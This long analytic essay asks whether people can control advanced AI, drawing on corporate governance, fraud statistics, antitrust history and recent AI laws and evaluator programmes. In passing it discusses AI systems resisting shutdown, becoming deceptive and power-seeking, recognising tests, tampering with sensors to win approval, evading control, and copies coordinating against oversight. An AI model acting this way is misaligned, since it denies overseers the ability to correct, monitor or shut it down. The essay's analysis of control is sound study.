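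In step 3, the chief executive soon cannot keep up. Suppose the company has 1,000 employees, each of whom makes one decision an hour that she would want to check, and each check takes her a minute. One hour for her is 50 hours for them, so they make 50,000 decisions in the time she checks 60. Aguirre, on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* (2025), gives the example of an AI asked to invent a fusion reactor. It may be unclear whether its owner wants 10 gigawatts or 100, but getting an answer could take hours or days, so the AI will probably decide for itself. Elsewhere Aguirre imagines a loyal AGI whose creator is a potted fern that has left it some notes and can answer one question a week.

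A difference in speed does the most damage to comprehensibility and decision override, two of Aguirre's five requirements for control. But the fern comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a chief executive can do much more than answer questions. She can set limits in advance, and machines can enforce them at their own pace, just as stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. She could also have the company's bank accounts freeze unless she renews its spending authority every hour. The company could then spend for at most 50 of its own hours without hearing from her. But this slows the company down, and a rival with a less careful chief executive might overtake it. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on step 4, a forecast about competition that could be wrong if the rivals all accept the same limits.

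She could also appoint deputies who work at the company's speed, as in the proposal that aligned AI systems supervise other AI systems. She still has to trust the deputies, and a chain of supervisors can fail at any link, as the experiments on nested oversight suggested. But examining a few deputies thoroughly is much easier than checking 50,000 decisions an hour. If she can't take back the authority she gives them, though, she has given up control, even if they run the company well.

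Aguirre accepts that people might be safe in that position. On the podcast he compares it to childhood, where parents try hard to keep their children safe but their children don't control them. He thinks people will probably need aligned superintelligence to survive, because they won't be able to control it.

### What machines need in order to last

Another argument denies that alignment would be enough. The systems theorist Forrest Landry developed it, and Remmelt Ellen has presented it in several essays under the name "substrate-needs convergence". It is about machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself without people. *Substrate Needs Convergence* describes the theory as holding that such machinery cannot, even in principle, remain compatible with biological life. The steps, based on the summary in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, are:

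1. The parts of the machinery affect their surroundings in countless ways, and no control method can constrain most of these effects.
2. Some effects happen to help the parts that cause them to last or multiply, so those parts become more common.
3. Machines need different conditions from people. Chip factories use extreme heat and toxic chemicals, for example, and finished chips can do without oxygen and water.
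4. So the machinery gradually changes the Earth to suit itself, until people can no longer live there.

This doesn't require any machine to want it, just as feathers evolved without any dinosaur planning to fly. The coffee robot resisted shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its goal. Here, according to the same essay, selection acts from outside on every part of the system, whatever the system's goals are.

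Step 1 is probably true, but people don't need to control most of the effects. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking every draught. People would need to keep a limited number of conditions, such as temperature and oxygen levels, within a safe range. They can measure both, and a planet's oxygen level changes slowly.

Step 2 depends on how well someone, or some other machine, removes harmful variants. Suppose a variant multiplies 1 + *s* times as fast as the rest in each generation, and inspectors remove a share *r* of it. Its share of the machinery grows only if

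(1 + *s*)(1 − *r*) > 1.

A variant with a 10% advantage therefore dies out if inspectors remove more than about 9% of its copies in every generation. Machines can also copy themselves far more accurately than animals do. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of its instructions, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption between checks. A majority vote can restore the instructions unless two copies are corrupted at once, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion if the failures are independent.

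In the discussion of *The Control Problem*, Ellen complains that people who hope error-correcting code will solve the problem don't understand what it involves in practice. He has a point, because such code can compare a file with a backup, but there is no backup of the Earth. Inspectors would have to decide which changes to the surroundings count as errors. Selection could also favour variants that escape inspection, as it favours bacteria that resist antibiotics, so the inspectors might remove a smaller share each time. If the inspectors are machines, selection acts on them as well. These difficulties are serious, but they do not show that inspection must fail.

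Other commenters did not think the argument's conclusion was logically necessary. One pointed out that machines could use the rest of the solar system, and that most Hindus have never accepted eating cows although it might benefit them. The commenter argued that if people can restrain themselves for centuries, machines designed to do so might last much longer, perhaps with failures so rare that nobody would expect one on geological timescales. Ellen replied that comparisons with people prove nothing about AGI. He argued that some machines in a large population would stay on Earth, and that a few decades of their presence would be enough to end civilisation.

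The commenter concluded that the argument shows at most that the problem is unsolvable in practice. Ellen answered that this would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That is fair, but a practical argument must show how likely the outcome is and how soon it might come, and the four steps show neither. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* summarises the argument without taking a side, but reports that its author became less sceptical of it after understanding it better.

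Selection could act much sooner through markets. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that companies and governments will adopt whichever AI agents best help them beat their rivals, and that those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. Some would make themselves essential to power grids and financial systems, and so be hard to switch off. But people choose which agents to use, and they can select for better traits, as they did when they bred dogs to be tamer than wolves. The danger is greatest where buyers can't see an agent's bad traits, or where they profit from those traits at other people's expense.

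### Losing influence without a revolt

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system rebelling. Their argument for this "gradual disempowerment" is roughly:

1. Economies, states and cultures have stayed fairly well aligned with people's interests because they could not thrive without people.
2. AI will become a better or cheaper alternative to people in almost every role.
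3. Firms and governments that keep people in those roles will lose out to those that replace them.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less power to insist.
5. So people will lose their influence, probably for ever.

A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies can ignore its citizens more easily than one that relies on income tax. Intent alignment doesn't prevent this, because each AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asks. It is also hard to use one institution to protect people from another. Voters might ask the state to save their jobs, but AI companies could spend part of their growing profits on influencing both the state and the voters.

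*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI might make better decisions and even increase people's effective control over events. It also suggests that people could deal with problems as they appear, and offers a guess that these problems are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. No calculation supports that figure, but even if every step in the argument for gradual disempowerment is plausible, other risks may be more urgent.

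Even if AI systems are aligned, the merits of handing decisions to them depend on whose aims they share. If a government's systems serve the government as an institution, its ministers may end up approving whatever the systems recommend. If the systems serve the president personally, the country may become a dictatorship.

People might also lose power but end up better off. The aristocracy lost much of its power during the Industrial Revolution, but many aristocrats still lived well. Pensioners live comfortably without working if they have savings. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and AI systems own the rest, people's investments grow by 5% a year and the AI systems' by 10%, and nobody spends any of it. After a century, people are about 130 times richer but own only 8% of the total. So trade and investment could make people very rich while they lose most of their economic influence. They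 would stay rich only as long as the law protected their property, and AI systems would by then have far more money to spend on changing the law. Land might also become so expensive that people could not buy much of it even if they were 130 times richer.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks that giving everyone a loyal AI representative would help a little but would not solve the problem, because states and corporations also act strategically in pursuit of their own goals. If they get better AI representatives than citizens do, a citizen may be much better advised than before and still have less influence.

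The most developed sociological criticism is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. He thinks it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without noticing or resisting. People act on what they expect to happen, as when a rumour about a bank starts a run on it. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. He warns that the most serious disruptions may come from such reactions as well as from the AI itself.

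Jedlička is right that steps 2 to 5 are not inevitable, since people can organise against any of them. But his historical examples come from times when governments and employers needed people, and a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early, when the loss of influence is still small and many people may not think it worth fighting.

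## What does our control of corporations show?

Corporations already hold much of the power that people fear losing to AI, and most people live with them in reasonable comfort. This has led some people to argue that societies could live with powerful AI on similar terms:

1. Large corporations act to achieve goals, chiefly profit.
2. They do many intellectual tasks better than any individual. Nobody could design a modern airliner alone.
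3. Their goals differ from humanity's, and nobody has worked out how to make the two match.
4. Societies have lived with them for centuries all the same, and no corporation has destroyed humanity.
5. So societies could live with superintelligent AI without first solving the problem of aligning it.

People who accept the comparison draw three different conclusions from it, often according to their politics. Some say corporations are the real threat and governments should restrain or abolish them. Others say corporations have made people much richer with fairly minor side effects, so superintelligence is nothing to fear. A more modest conclusion is that people control corporations well enough to benefit from them, and that the methods may be worth copying.

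*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, rejects the two bolder conclusions. It argues that calling corporations the real danger changes the subject, unless someone has shown that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely. It also argues that calling superintelligence no more dangerous than a corporation assumes that anything with a precedent is safe. Neither objection affects the modest conclusion, which depends on how similar corporations and superintelligences are and on how well the methods work.

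### An argument that proves too much

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses corporations to test the usual argument for AI catastrophe. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.) She takes the argument and writes "corporation" where it had "superhuman AI". Shortened, the result is:

1. Corporations will probably be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour pays.
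2. Their goals will probably be disastrous for people. It is hard to find a useful goal that stays safe however far a corporation pursues it. It is easy to find one, such as maximising revenue, that is useful for a while and ruinous later.
3. Corporations with bad goals will take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually accumulating money and power.
4. So the future will probably be very bad.

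Corporations do cause problems of roughly this kind, but few people expect them to end humanity. Grace reasons that if the argument fails for corporations, it must be missing something when applied to AI. She expects the reply that corporations are made up of people who can rein them in, or that they are not clever or coherent enough to take over. Any of these may be true, but then the argument about AI has to mention it and show that AI is different.

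Alignment researchers have answered that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity. A firm with two million employees employs only about one in 4,000 people worldwide, and those employees only partly share its aims and spend much of their time coordinating. AI systems may have no such limit on their power. Developers also have a reason to keep building more powerful systems, because some things people want from AI, such as an end to all disease, may be harder to achieve than taking over the world.

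This reply is good, but it changes the argument. Bad goals no longer lead to catastrophe by themselves, and the conclusion now depends heavily on a forecast that AI will outgrow everything that could restrain it. Grace doubts that forecast too. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI system somewhat cleverer than any person would therefore be more like a brilliant employee than a rival civilisation. That is a reason not to expect one such system to take over in a week, but it is less reassuring about a million copies, which would be ten times the Manhattan Project's workforce. Grace calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

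Others object that corporations are too weak an example. If the most powerful AI systems are the most dangerous, they should be compared with the most powerful human organisations, and the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any firm. Governments also have a worse record than corporations. They have built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them several times, and some have killed millions of their own citizens. But no government has ever ruled everybody or lasted for ever.

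Corporations might have a similar record if nobody had stopped them. No government would let a firm keep nuclear weapons. For a long time, no state in India was strong enough to stop the British East India Company, and it grew from a trading firm into a ruler with its own army, taxes and laws. Modern firms therefore have a milder record partly because stronger states restrain them.

### What a thousand people can do together

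Bostrom distinguished minds with superhuman speed, minds with superhuman quality, and groups that are superhuman because many members combine their work. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* places corporations closest to the third category, though Bostrom reserved the term "collective superintelligence" for groups far more powerful than any that exist now.

Corporations do best when people can divide a task. Arbital points out that Boeing's best airliner is probably far better than any that one of its engineers could design, because one engineer understands engines, another wings and another electronics. The company's knowledge is broader than any one person's, but each part of the aircraft is only about as good as human specialists can make it.

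Other tasks do not divide so well. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. It could pick its strongest player, but her colleagues could add little, and she would lose to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a crowd who voted on their moves over the internet.

Inventing a strategy is somewhere in between, because many people can each suggest one and the firm can choose the best. Suppose the quality of a person's ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so that about two-thirds of them score between 80 and 120. If *N* people each have one idea, the best of them scores on average

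100 + 20 × *m*(*N*),

where *m*(*N*) is the average of the largest of *N* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Number of people | Average score of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 228 |

The first nine extra people add 31 points, the next 90 add 19, and the next 900 add 15. A group of 1,000 is still impressive, since one person has an idea that scores 165 only about once in 1,700 attempts. But each of the group's ideas could have come from one person working alone.

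Real firms do worse than this, because colleagues tend to think alike and managers do not always recognise the best idea. If any two people's scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 ideas falls from 165 to 146. If the manager's rating of each idea also has a random error with a standard deviation of 20, the idea she picks averages about 126, which is lower than the average a perfect judge would get from ten independent people.

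An AI system can avoid these limits because its designers can improve its ordinary ideas. If those averaged 170, one copy would usually outdo the 1,000 people on its first attempt. The system also doesn't need a person to choose the best idea. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that a commentator thought was a mistake, but the move contributed greatly to its win in that game. A human team whose captain had to approve every move would probably have rejected it.

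Speed is another difference. Corporations get through a great deal of work, but they can't make a decision faster than the people responsible for it, and adding more people usually slows it down. Governments are slow too, and they can regulate firms partly because firms are no faster. The slow chief executive in the last section would have had little trouble controlling her company if its staff had lived at her pace.

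### Staff who can refuse

A firm that wants to double in size has to hire strangers, train them and give them a reason to cooperate. An AI system could run more copies of itself as computing power became available. According to Arbital, such copies can be expected to cooperate perfectly. That may be too strong, since copies with different instructions could conflict. But easier cooperation is still a real advantage over people. Many coups, for example, fail because the plotters can't trust each other.

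Arbital adds that firms show little interest in improving how they think. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. A firm also cannot redesign its employees' brains, whereas an AI system might be able to redesign its own algorithms.

The most important difference may be that a corporation can do only what its staff are willing to do. Tobacco companies knowingly sold a deadly product, but their employees would still have refused to help turn everyone, themselves included, into paperclips. Employees also have their own interests. If a firm had a rival's chief executive murdered, as Arbital observes, much of the benefit would go to people other than those risking prison. Employees can refuse, resign or call the police, and each knows that the others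 can too.

Staff also understand much that nobody has to write down. Congress tells the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to aim for maximum employment and stable prices, and nobody worries that it will stabilise prices by closing all the shops. The people who work there know what Congress left unsaid, and mostly agree with it. If an AI system with the same powers behaved equally well, many researchers would say that alignment was solved.

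Grace thinks AI could learn such things from examples. Programs that learned to draw human faces rarely leave out the nose, although nobody gave them a rule about noses. Her critics reply that a system trained on human approval learns to produce what looks good to people, which is not always what is good. A system that controlled its own sensors could earn approval by making them show that all was well even when it wasn't. Managers are similarly tempted to make the accounts look good when their pay depends on them.

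The comparison so far assumes that people do the work in corporations. If a corporation replaced most of its employees with AI systems, it would lose the safeguard that reluctant staff provide, and the success of past controls would be weaker evidence about that corporation too.

### How states tried to limit firms

In a firm, shareholders are the principals and managers are their agents. Suppose a manager owns 1% of a company, and false accounts would raise his bonus by $1 million but eventually cost the company $20 million. His share of the loss is $200,000, so he gains $800,000 if nobody catches him. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, describe fraud as one of the costs of this arrangement, which economists have studied closely since the 1970s.

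Shareholders can give the manager more shares, watch him more closely or punish him afterwards. None of these works perfectly. Giving him shares, for example, makes him care about the share price, but he can also raise the price with false accounts.

States add another layer of control, with the public as principal and the firm as agent. A charter sets out what the firm may do. Disclosure and audits let outsiders see what it has done, and licensing can keep it out of a market until it complies. When it does harm, liability law can make the firm, its directors or its owners pay. Antitrust law limits its power over competitors and customers. As a last resort, a court can dissolve the firm, which is the corporate equivalent of shutting down an AI system.

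American states tried nearly all of these in the 19th century, as Lamoreaux (2023) describes in *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age*. In the 1840s and 1850s many states began to let anyone form a corporation under general rules, and they used those rules to keep corporations small. Massachusetts capped a manufacturer's capital at $200,000, and Pennsylvania limited a company's existence to 20 years. Corporations generally could not own shares in one another, and a merger needed the consent of every shareholder. But officials hardly checked whether corporations obeyed, because lawmakers thought the threats of dissolution and personal liability would be enough.

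Standard Oil's lawyers devised a trust to get around Ohio law, which did not let the company hold shares in the refiners it wanted to control. The refiners' shareholders handed their shares to a board of trustees, which Standard's officers dominated, and received certificates in exchange. Standard had about 4% of the country's oil-refining capacity in 1870, and by the early 1880s it controlled about 90% of the country's refiners.

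States responded with antitrust laws and with lawsuits to revoke the charters of firms that had joined trusts. The lawsuits usually succeeded, because prosecutors had to prove only that a firm had exceeded its charter, not that it had harmed competition. In 1892 the Ohio Supreme Court came close to dissolving Standard Oil, but instead ordered it to cut its ties with the trust. Standard evaded the order.

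By then, New Jersey had offered such firms a better way to escape. In 1888 it changed its law to let corporations own shares in one another and merge more easily, and most of the large combinations gradually moved there. According to the SEC Historical Society, the state earned so much from corporate fees and taxes that it needed no other revenue, until Delaware took over its role.

Lamoreaux thinks historians exaggerate when they describe this, as they often do, as a race to the bottom in which states competed for corporations by weakening their laws. By 1903 only 13 states had made mergers easier and only six allowed corporations to hold each other's shares, while 22 still limited how long a corporation could last. States also made firms from elsewhere obey local rules. From 1897, for example, an outside firm without a licence could not sue in Illinois courts.

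She also finds that the states most likely to give up prosecuting trusts were those where big firms had invested the most and would have found it hardest to leave, so firms' ability to leave was not the main reason states gave up. Most of the combinations had their headquarters in the East, where state governments became less active against them over time. Prosecutions continued for longer in the West, where farmers' groups were stronger. Firms therefore weakened state control more by becoming important to the states than by leaving them.

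Her comparison of seven industrial states also shows which rules lasted. The table shows how many states had each rule in their laws of the 1870s and how many had it in their first modern corporation laws, passed between 1890 and 1933.

| Rule | 1870s | First modern law |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on capital | 3 | 0 |
| Ceiling on borrowing | 6 | 2 |
| Limit on the firm's lifespan | 4 | 1 |
| Annual report | 5 | 5 |
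| Directors or officers personally liable for breaking the rules | 5 | 7 |

Rules that limited what a firm could become mostly disappeared as industry grew. Massachusetts raised its ceiling on a firm's capital from $200,000 to $500,000 in 1870 and had abolished it by 1903. Reporting requirements, and rules that held particular people responsible for a firm's conduct, survived much better. The disappearance of the limits is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep AI weak permanently, because the pressure to relax a limit increases with the money people can make by exceeding it.

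The history also shows that a single gap can defeat a written rule. Standard's lawyers found one in Ohio's law, and the states took years to close it. Modern multinationals employ teams of accountants to find similar gaps that reduce their taxes. A capable AI system could search for gaps far more cheaply than lawyers and accountants do, and might find some they would never think of.

### How much fraud goes undetected

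Making firms report is useful only if the reports are true. Dyck and colleagues estimated how often investigators catch the false ones by studying the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen had audited the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. About a fifth of large listed American companies were also Andersen's clients. They had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched their accounts for the next scandal. The reasoning is:

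1. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other firms. Dyck and colleagues compared them on eight measures and found no sign that they were.
2. Afterwards, the extra scrutiny exposed all the frauds that Andersen's clients had already begun.
3. Other firms received ordinary scrutiny. So the share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny catches is

(rate of exposed fraud at other firms) / (rate of exposed fraud at Andersen's former clients).

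If investigators exposed fraud at 2% of other firms and 6% of Andersen's former clients, for example, ordinary scrutiny would catch one fraud in three. Estimates of the share caught range from 29% to 52%, depending on what counts as fraud. The best single estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

Step 2 is surely not quite true, but correcting it would lower the estimated share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny catches. If some of the frauds at Andersen's clients stayed hidden, that share is less than a third. Other firms probably also came under more scrutiny than usual after Enron, which would make the estimate too high as well.

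Dyck and colleagues conclude that about 10% of large listed American firms commit securities fraud in an average year, and that 41% misreport their accounts in some way, excluding clerical errors. The 41% figure is less certain, as *Fraud Power Laws* cites research that puts the share of firms that misreport each year at between 10% and 22%. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because firms settle these cases before a verdict and no court establishes what anyone intended.

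A fraud destroys about 25% of a company's share value if investigators expose it and about 11% if they don't. With a third of frauds exposed, the average loss is about 16%. If 10% of firms commit fraud, shareholders lose about 1.6% of the value of all listed companies each year, or $830 billion in 2021.

Regulators catch only some corporate fraud. From 2001 to 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, issued an average of 54 enforcement releases a year about accounting and auditing, while shareholders brought 220 class actions. The SEC doesn't have the budget to pursue every fraud. More control can still be worth the money. After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which cost companies about $19.9 billion a year to comply with. Dyck and colleagues calculate that the law would pay for itself if it reduced the share of firms committing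 fraud by one percentage point.

These figures cover lies to investors and leave out most of the harm that firms do to workers, customers and neighbours. But they are useful evidence about oversight, because the overseers had advantages that people overseeing a superintelligence may lack. Auditors are about as clever as the managers they check, work at the same speed, and have a legal right to see the books. Even so, auditors and everyone else who was watching missed about two frauds in three.

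Andersen's former clients also provide some encouragement. The same kind of people found about three times as much fraud there when they had stronger reasons to look. This means much of the fraud had stayed hidden because nobody tried hard enough to find it, and more effort would help. But effort may not be enough if an AI system's work is beyond what its overseers can understand.

Societies can tolerate a one-in-ten rate of fraud because the losses are limited. Investors who lose money in one company usually have shares in others, and the courts can recover part of the loss. The record of corporate control is therefore good evidence that people can live with powerful agents that often deceive them, as long as no single deception is fatal.

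### What is easier with AI

In some respects an AI system should be easier to control than a firm. Testers can copy a model, put it in the same situation thousands of times and vary one detail at a time, which nobody can do with a firm. The experimenters who asked AI agents to stop work, for example, ran 63,000 tests on seven models.

Repeated trials also let a tester put an upper bound on the risk. If she runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 3/*n*, or three in 10,000 after 10,000 trials. A regulator has only one Enron to observe, and can't see how it behaves in a crisis until one happens.

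The weak point is the phrase "under those conditions". Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Some AI models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, can also recognise tests.

Inspectors can also record all of a model's internal activity and run the model again with part of that activity changed, which they can't do with a board of directors, though they still understand only some of what they see. When a model misbehaves, developers can retrain it, test the new version and replace every copy. A court can fine a company but can't ensure that its managers learn from the fine. However, a flaw that survives testing will be present in every copy of a model, while fraud at one firm doesn't mean that every other firm is committing the same fraud at the same time.

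AI systems also start with fewer legal powers. A corporation can own property, sign contracts, sue, and spend its own money on lobbying. Grace points out that AI systems may have no such rights, and that the income from their work may go to the people who own them. People could choose to keep these limits, which would make it harder for an AI system to become rich and influential the way Standard Oil did. The limits would not stop a system that stole money or persuaded someone to act on its behalf.

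Lawmakers also have the temporary advantage that nobody has yet built a superintelligence. They could have rules in place before one exists to defend its position, whereas the states tried to break up the oil trust only after it controlled most of an industry. But the companies trying to build a superintelligence are already large, rich and important to the places where they invest.

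## Can law and supervision control AI systems without a technical solution?

Lawmakers don't have to settle what AI systems should value before they make rules for them. Societies never settled what employees or firms should want either. They mostly prohibited certain acts and punished whoever committed them. Suppose an AI system could gain *g* from a harmful act, the chance that someone catches it and makes it pay is *q*, and paying would cost it *L*. A system that weighs gains against losses will refrain if

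*q* × *L* > *g*.

Law and supervision can control an AI system only if people notice the harm while they can still respond, the threat of a penalty changes what the system does, and the enforcer stays stronger than the system. If an act would kill everyone, the size of the penalty makes no difference, because nobody would be left to impose it.

### Sharing a law with machines

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care more about whether future robots obey the law than about what the robots value. He compared this to having to choose a new country to live in. Most people would look for a place where they could earn a living, buy things cheaply and not get robbed, and few would choose by reading surveys of each population's values. Once robots are far more capable than people, Hanson thinks the choice is more like picking a country to retire in. People would have little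 to sell, but they could live well on their savings if the robots respected property rights. He expects this to work if the robots keep the peace with people under the same law that they use among themselves.

It isn't obvious why powerful AI systems would keep a law that protects people who can't defend themselves. One answer is that robbing a weak group is hard to organise and sets a bad precedent. Suppose ten AI systems each hold 9% of the world's power and people hold the other 10%. Six systems would have 54%, enough to take everything people own, and each would gain about 1.7 percentage points. But any of the six might be the next victim and lose its own 9 points, so the robbery is worthwhile only if each system puts that risk below about 19%. The ringleader also has to recruit five partners, and any of them could report the plan.

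Both protections are weaker among machines. Six copies of one model might reach the same decision without exchanging messages that anyone could report. The systems might also expect the robberies to stop with people, because the line between people and machines is so obvious. These weaknesses are a reason to keep people and AI systems under the same courts, and to have many different kinds of AI. Neither measure helps against one system that is stronger than everyone else combined, because it needs no partners.

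To be an alternative to alignment, Hanson's proposal also needs penalties that work on AI systems that don't care about the law at all. If developers could reliably make a system respect the law for its own sake, they could probably give it other values too.

### A company owned by people and run by AIs

Weitzel argues in *AI Governance as Corporate Governance* that corporate lawyers have studied the alignment problem for a century under other names. They discuss an agent's failure to serve its user as agency costs, and the question of whether a firm serves society as corporate purpose. He applied one of their solutions, a governance structure with several tiers, to AI systems, and it improved both control and performance compared with a single AI agent. This result is useful evidence about systems that people can still judge, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence, whose work they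 might not understand.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company for AI agents, because a court can't punish an AI it can't identify. In their example, a man lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody can find the one that approved the plan.

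Courts would need two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification links an AI's action to a person who may be liable. This often won't be enough, because owners can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do, just as a shop can't prevent every crime by its staff. "Thick" identification identifies the AIs that share a set of goals, so that a penalty falls on whoever can change the behaviour.

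Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna may even confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, and a court has to punish both. Two copies of an AI model might be like either pair, and this uncertainty also affects shutdown. If all copies of a model share one goal, the model may have no reason to resist the end of a single conversation, because the other copies will continue the work.

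Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. It is meant to work like this:

1. Every legally valid action by an A-corp carries a digital certificate unique to that company, so anyone can trace the action to the human owners.
2. The owners give the certificate to a managing AI, which can pass limited permissions to other AIs.
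3. Almost any goal requires money, energy and computing power, and AIs would hold these through A-corps.
4. If the manager gives authority to an AI with different goals, that AI may spend the company's resources or commit crimes for which the company gets the blame. The manager therefore shares control only with AIs whose goals it has tested.
5. A-corps that choose badly run out of money and computing power. The survivors behave as though they had one coherent set of goals.
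6. Paying damages would leave such a company with less to spend on its goals. It therefore takes precautions, even if none of its AIs cares about the law.

The certificate provides thin identification, and property is supposed to provide thick identification. The idea cleverly uses a familiar danger as leverage. An A-corp needs its money, much as the coffee robot needs to stay on, so it has a reason to avoid fines.

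A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an A-corp has $1 million and enforcers catch a third of violations, as they do with corporate fraud. Its expected loss is at most about $333,000, so no fine will deter an act that earns it $500,000. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring insurance or a minimum amount of capital. Penalties can also come too late to deter an AI. If its only task ends on Friday, it loses nothing when a court orders damages next year.

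Step 5 is the weakest. Competition eliminates companies that waste resources, but not those that profit from undetected harm, and it may even favour the ones that hide it best. An A-corp could also look for the most lenient jurisdiction, as the American trusts did when they moved to New Jersey. Arbel and colleagues would respond with rules at chokepoints, such as access to American markets and computing power. Those rules would do little against an AI that steals its computing power and never registers.

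Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation to show sceptics that AI responds to incentives. In it, language models change their behaviour when the legal payoffs change. This supports the claim that current models can take penalties into account, though a model in a simulation has nothing of its own to lose. The proposal would also let AI systems own property, which they can't do now. A rich and well-organised A-corp would be easier to sue than many anonymous agents, but it would also have more to spend on lawyers and lobbyists. The wealth that gives an A-corp something to lose may therefore make it harder for the enforcer to stay stronger than the A-corp.

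### Laws for the companies that build AI

Laws aimed at AI developers work by threatening managers with fines or prison, so they don't depend on an AI system fearing anything. They control the AI itself only indirectly, because the threat of a fine can make a company try harder but doesn't give it the knowledge to control a system it doesn't understand.

Three American states have passed such laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York law, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits.

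| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

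California's law covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it requires those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework. New York uses the same revenue threshold. As Arbel and colleagues note, California counts a model's "evading the control" of its developer or user among the catastrophic risks that companies must assess. Companies must also report a model that deceptively subverts their controls outside a test, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. They may therefore have to report a partial loss of control before anyone gets hurt.

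These deadlines are short for a government, but a system that works 50 times as fast as people could do five months of work in 72 hours and about two years of work in 15 days. The penalties are also small. A first violation in New York costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company above the threshold and far less for the largest. Managers may worry more about publicity and lawsuits.

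The duties in the table don't limit what a company may build. Judging by the states' experience with ordinary corporations, that probably makes the duties easier to meet, but it also means a developer can meet all of them and still build something it can't control.

### Examiners inside the companies

A regulator who relies on a company's reports learns only what the company knows and chooses to write down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, and cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that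 six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require the evaluators to remove certain sensitive information from their reports but can't veto the reports.

OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

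METR's work at Anthropic has already produced a useful early measurement for anyone worried about AI systems that build their successors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there for eleven weeks from August, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

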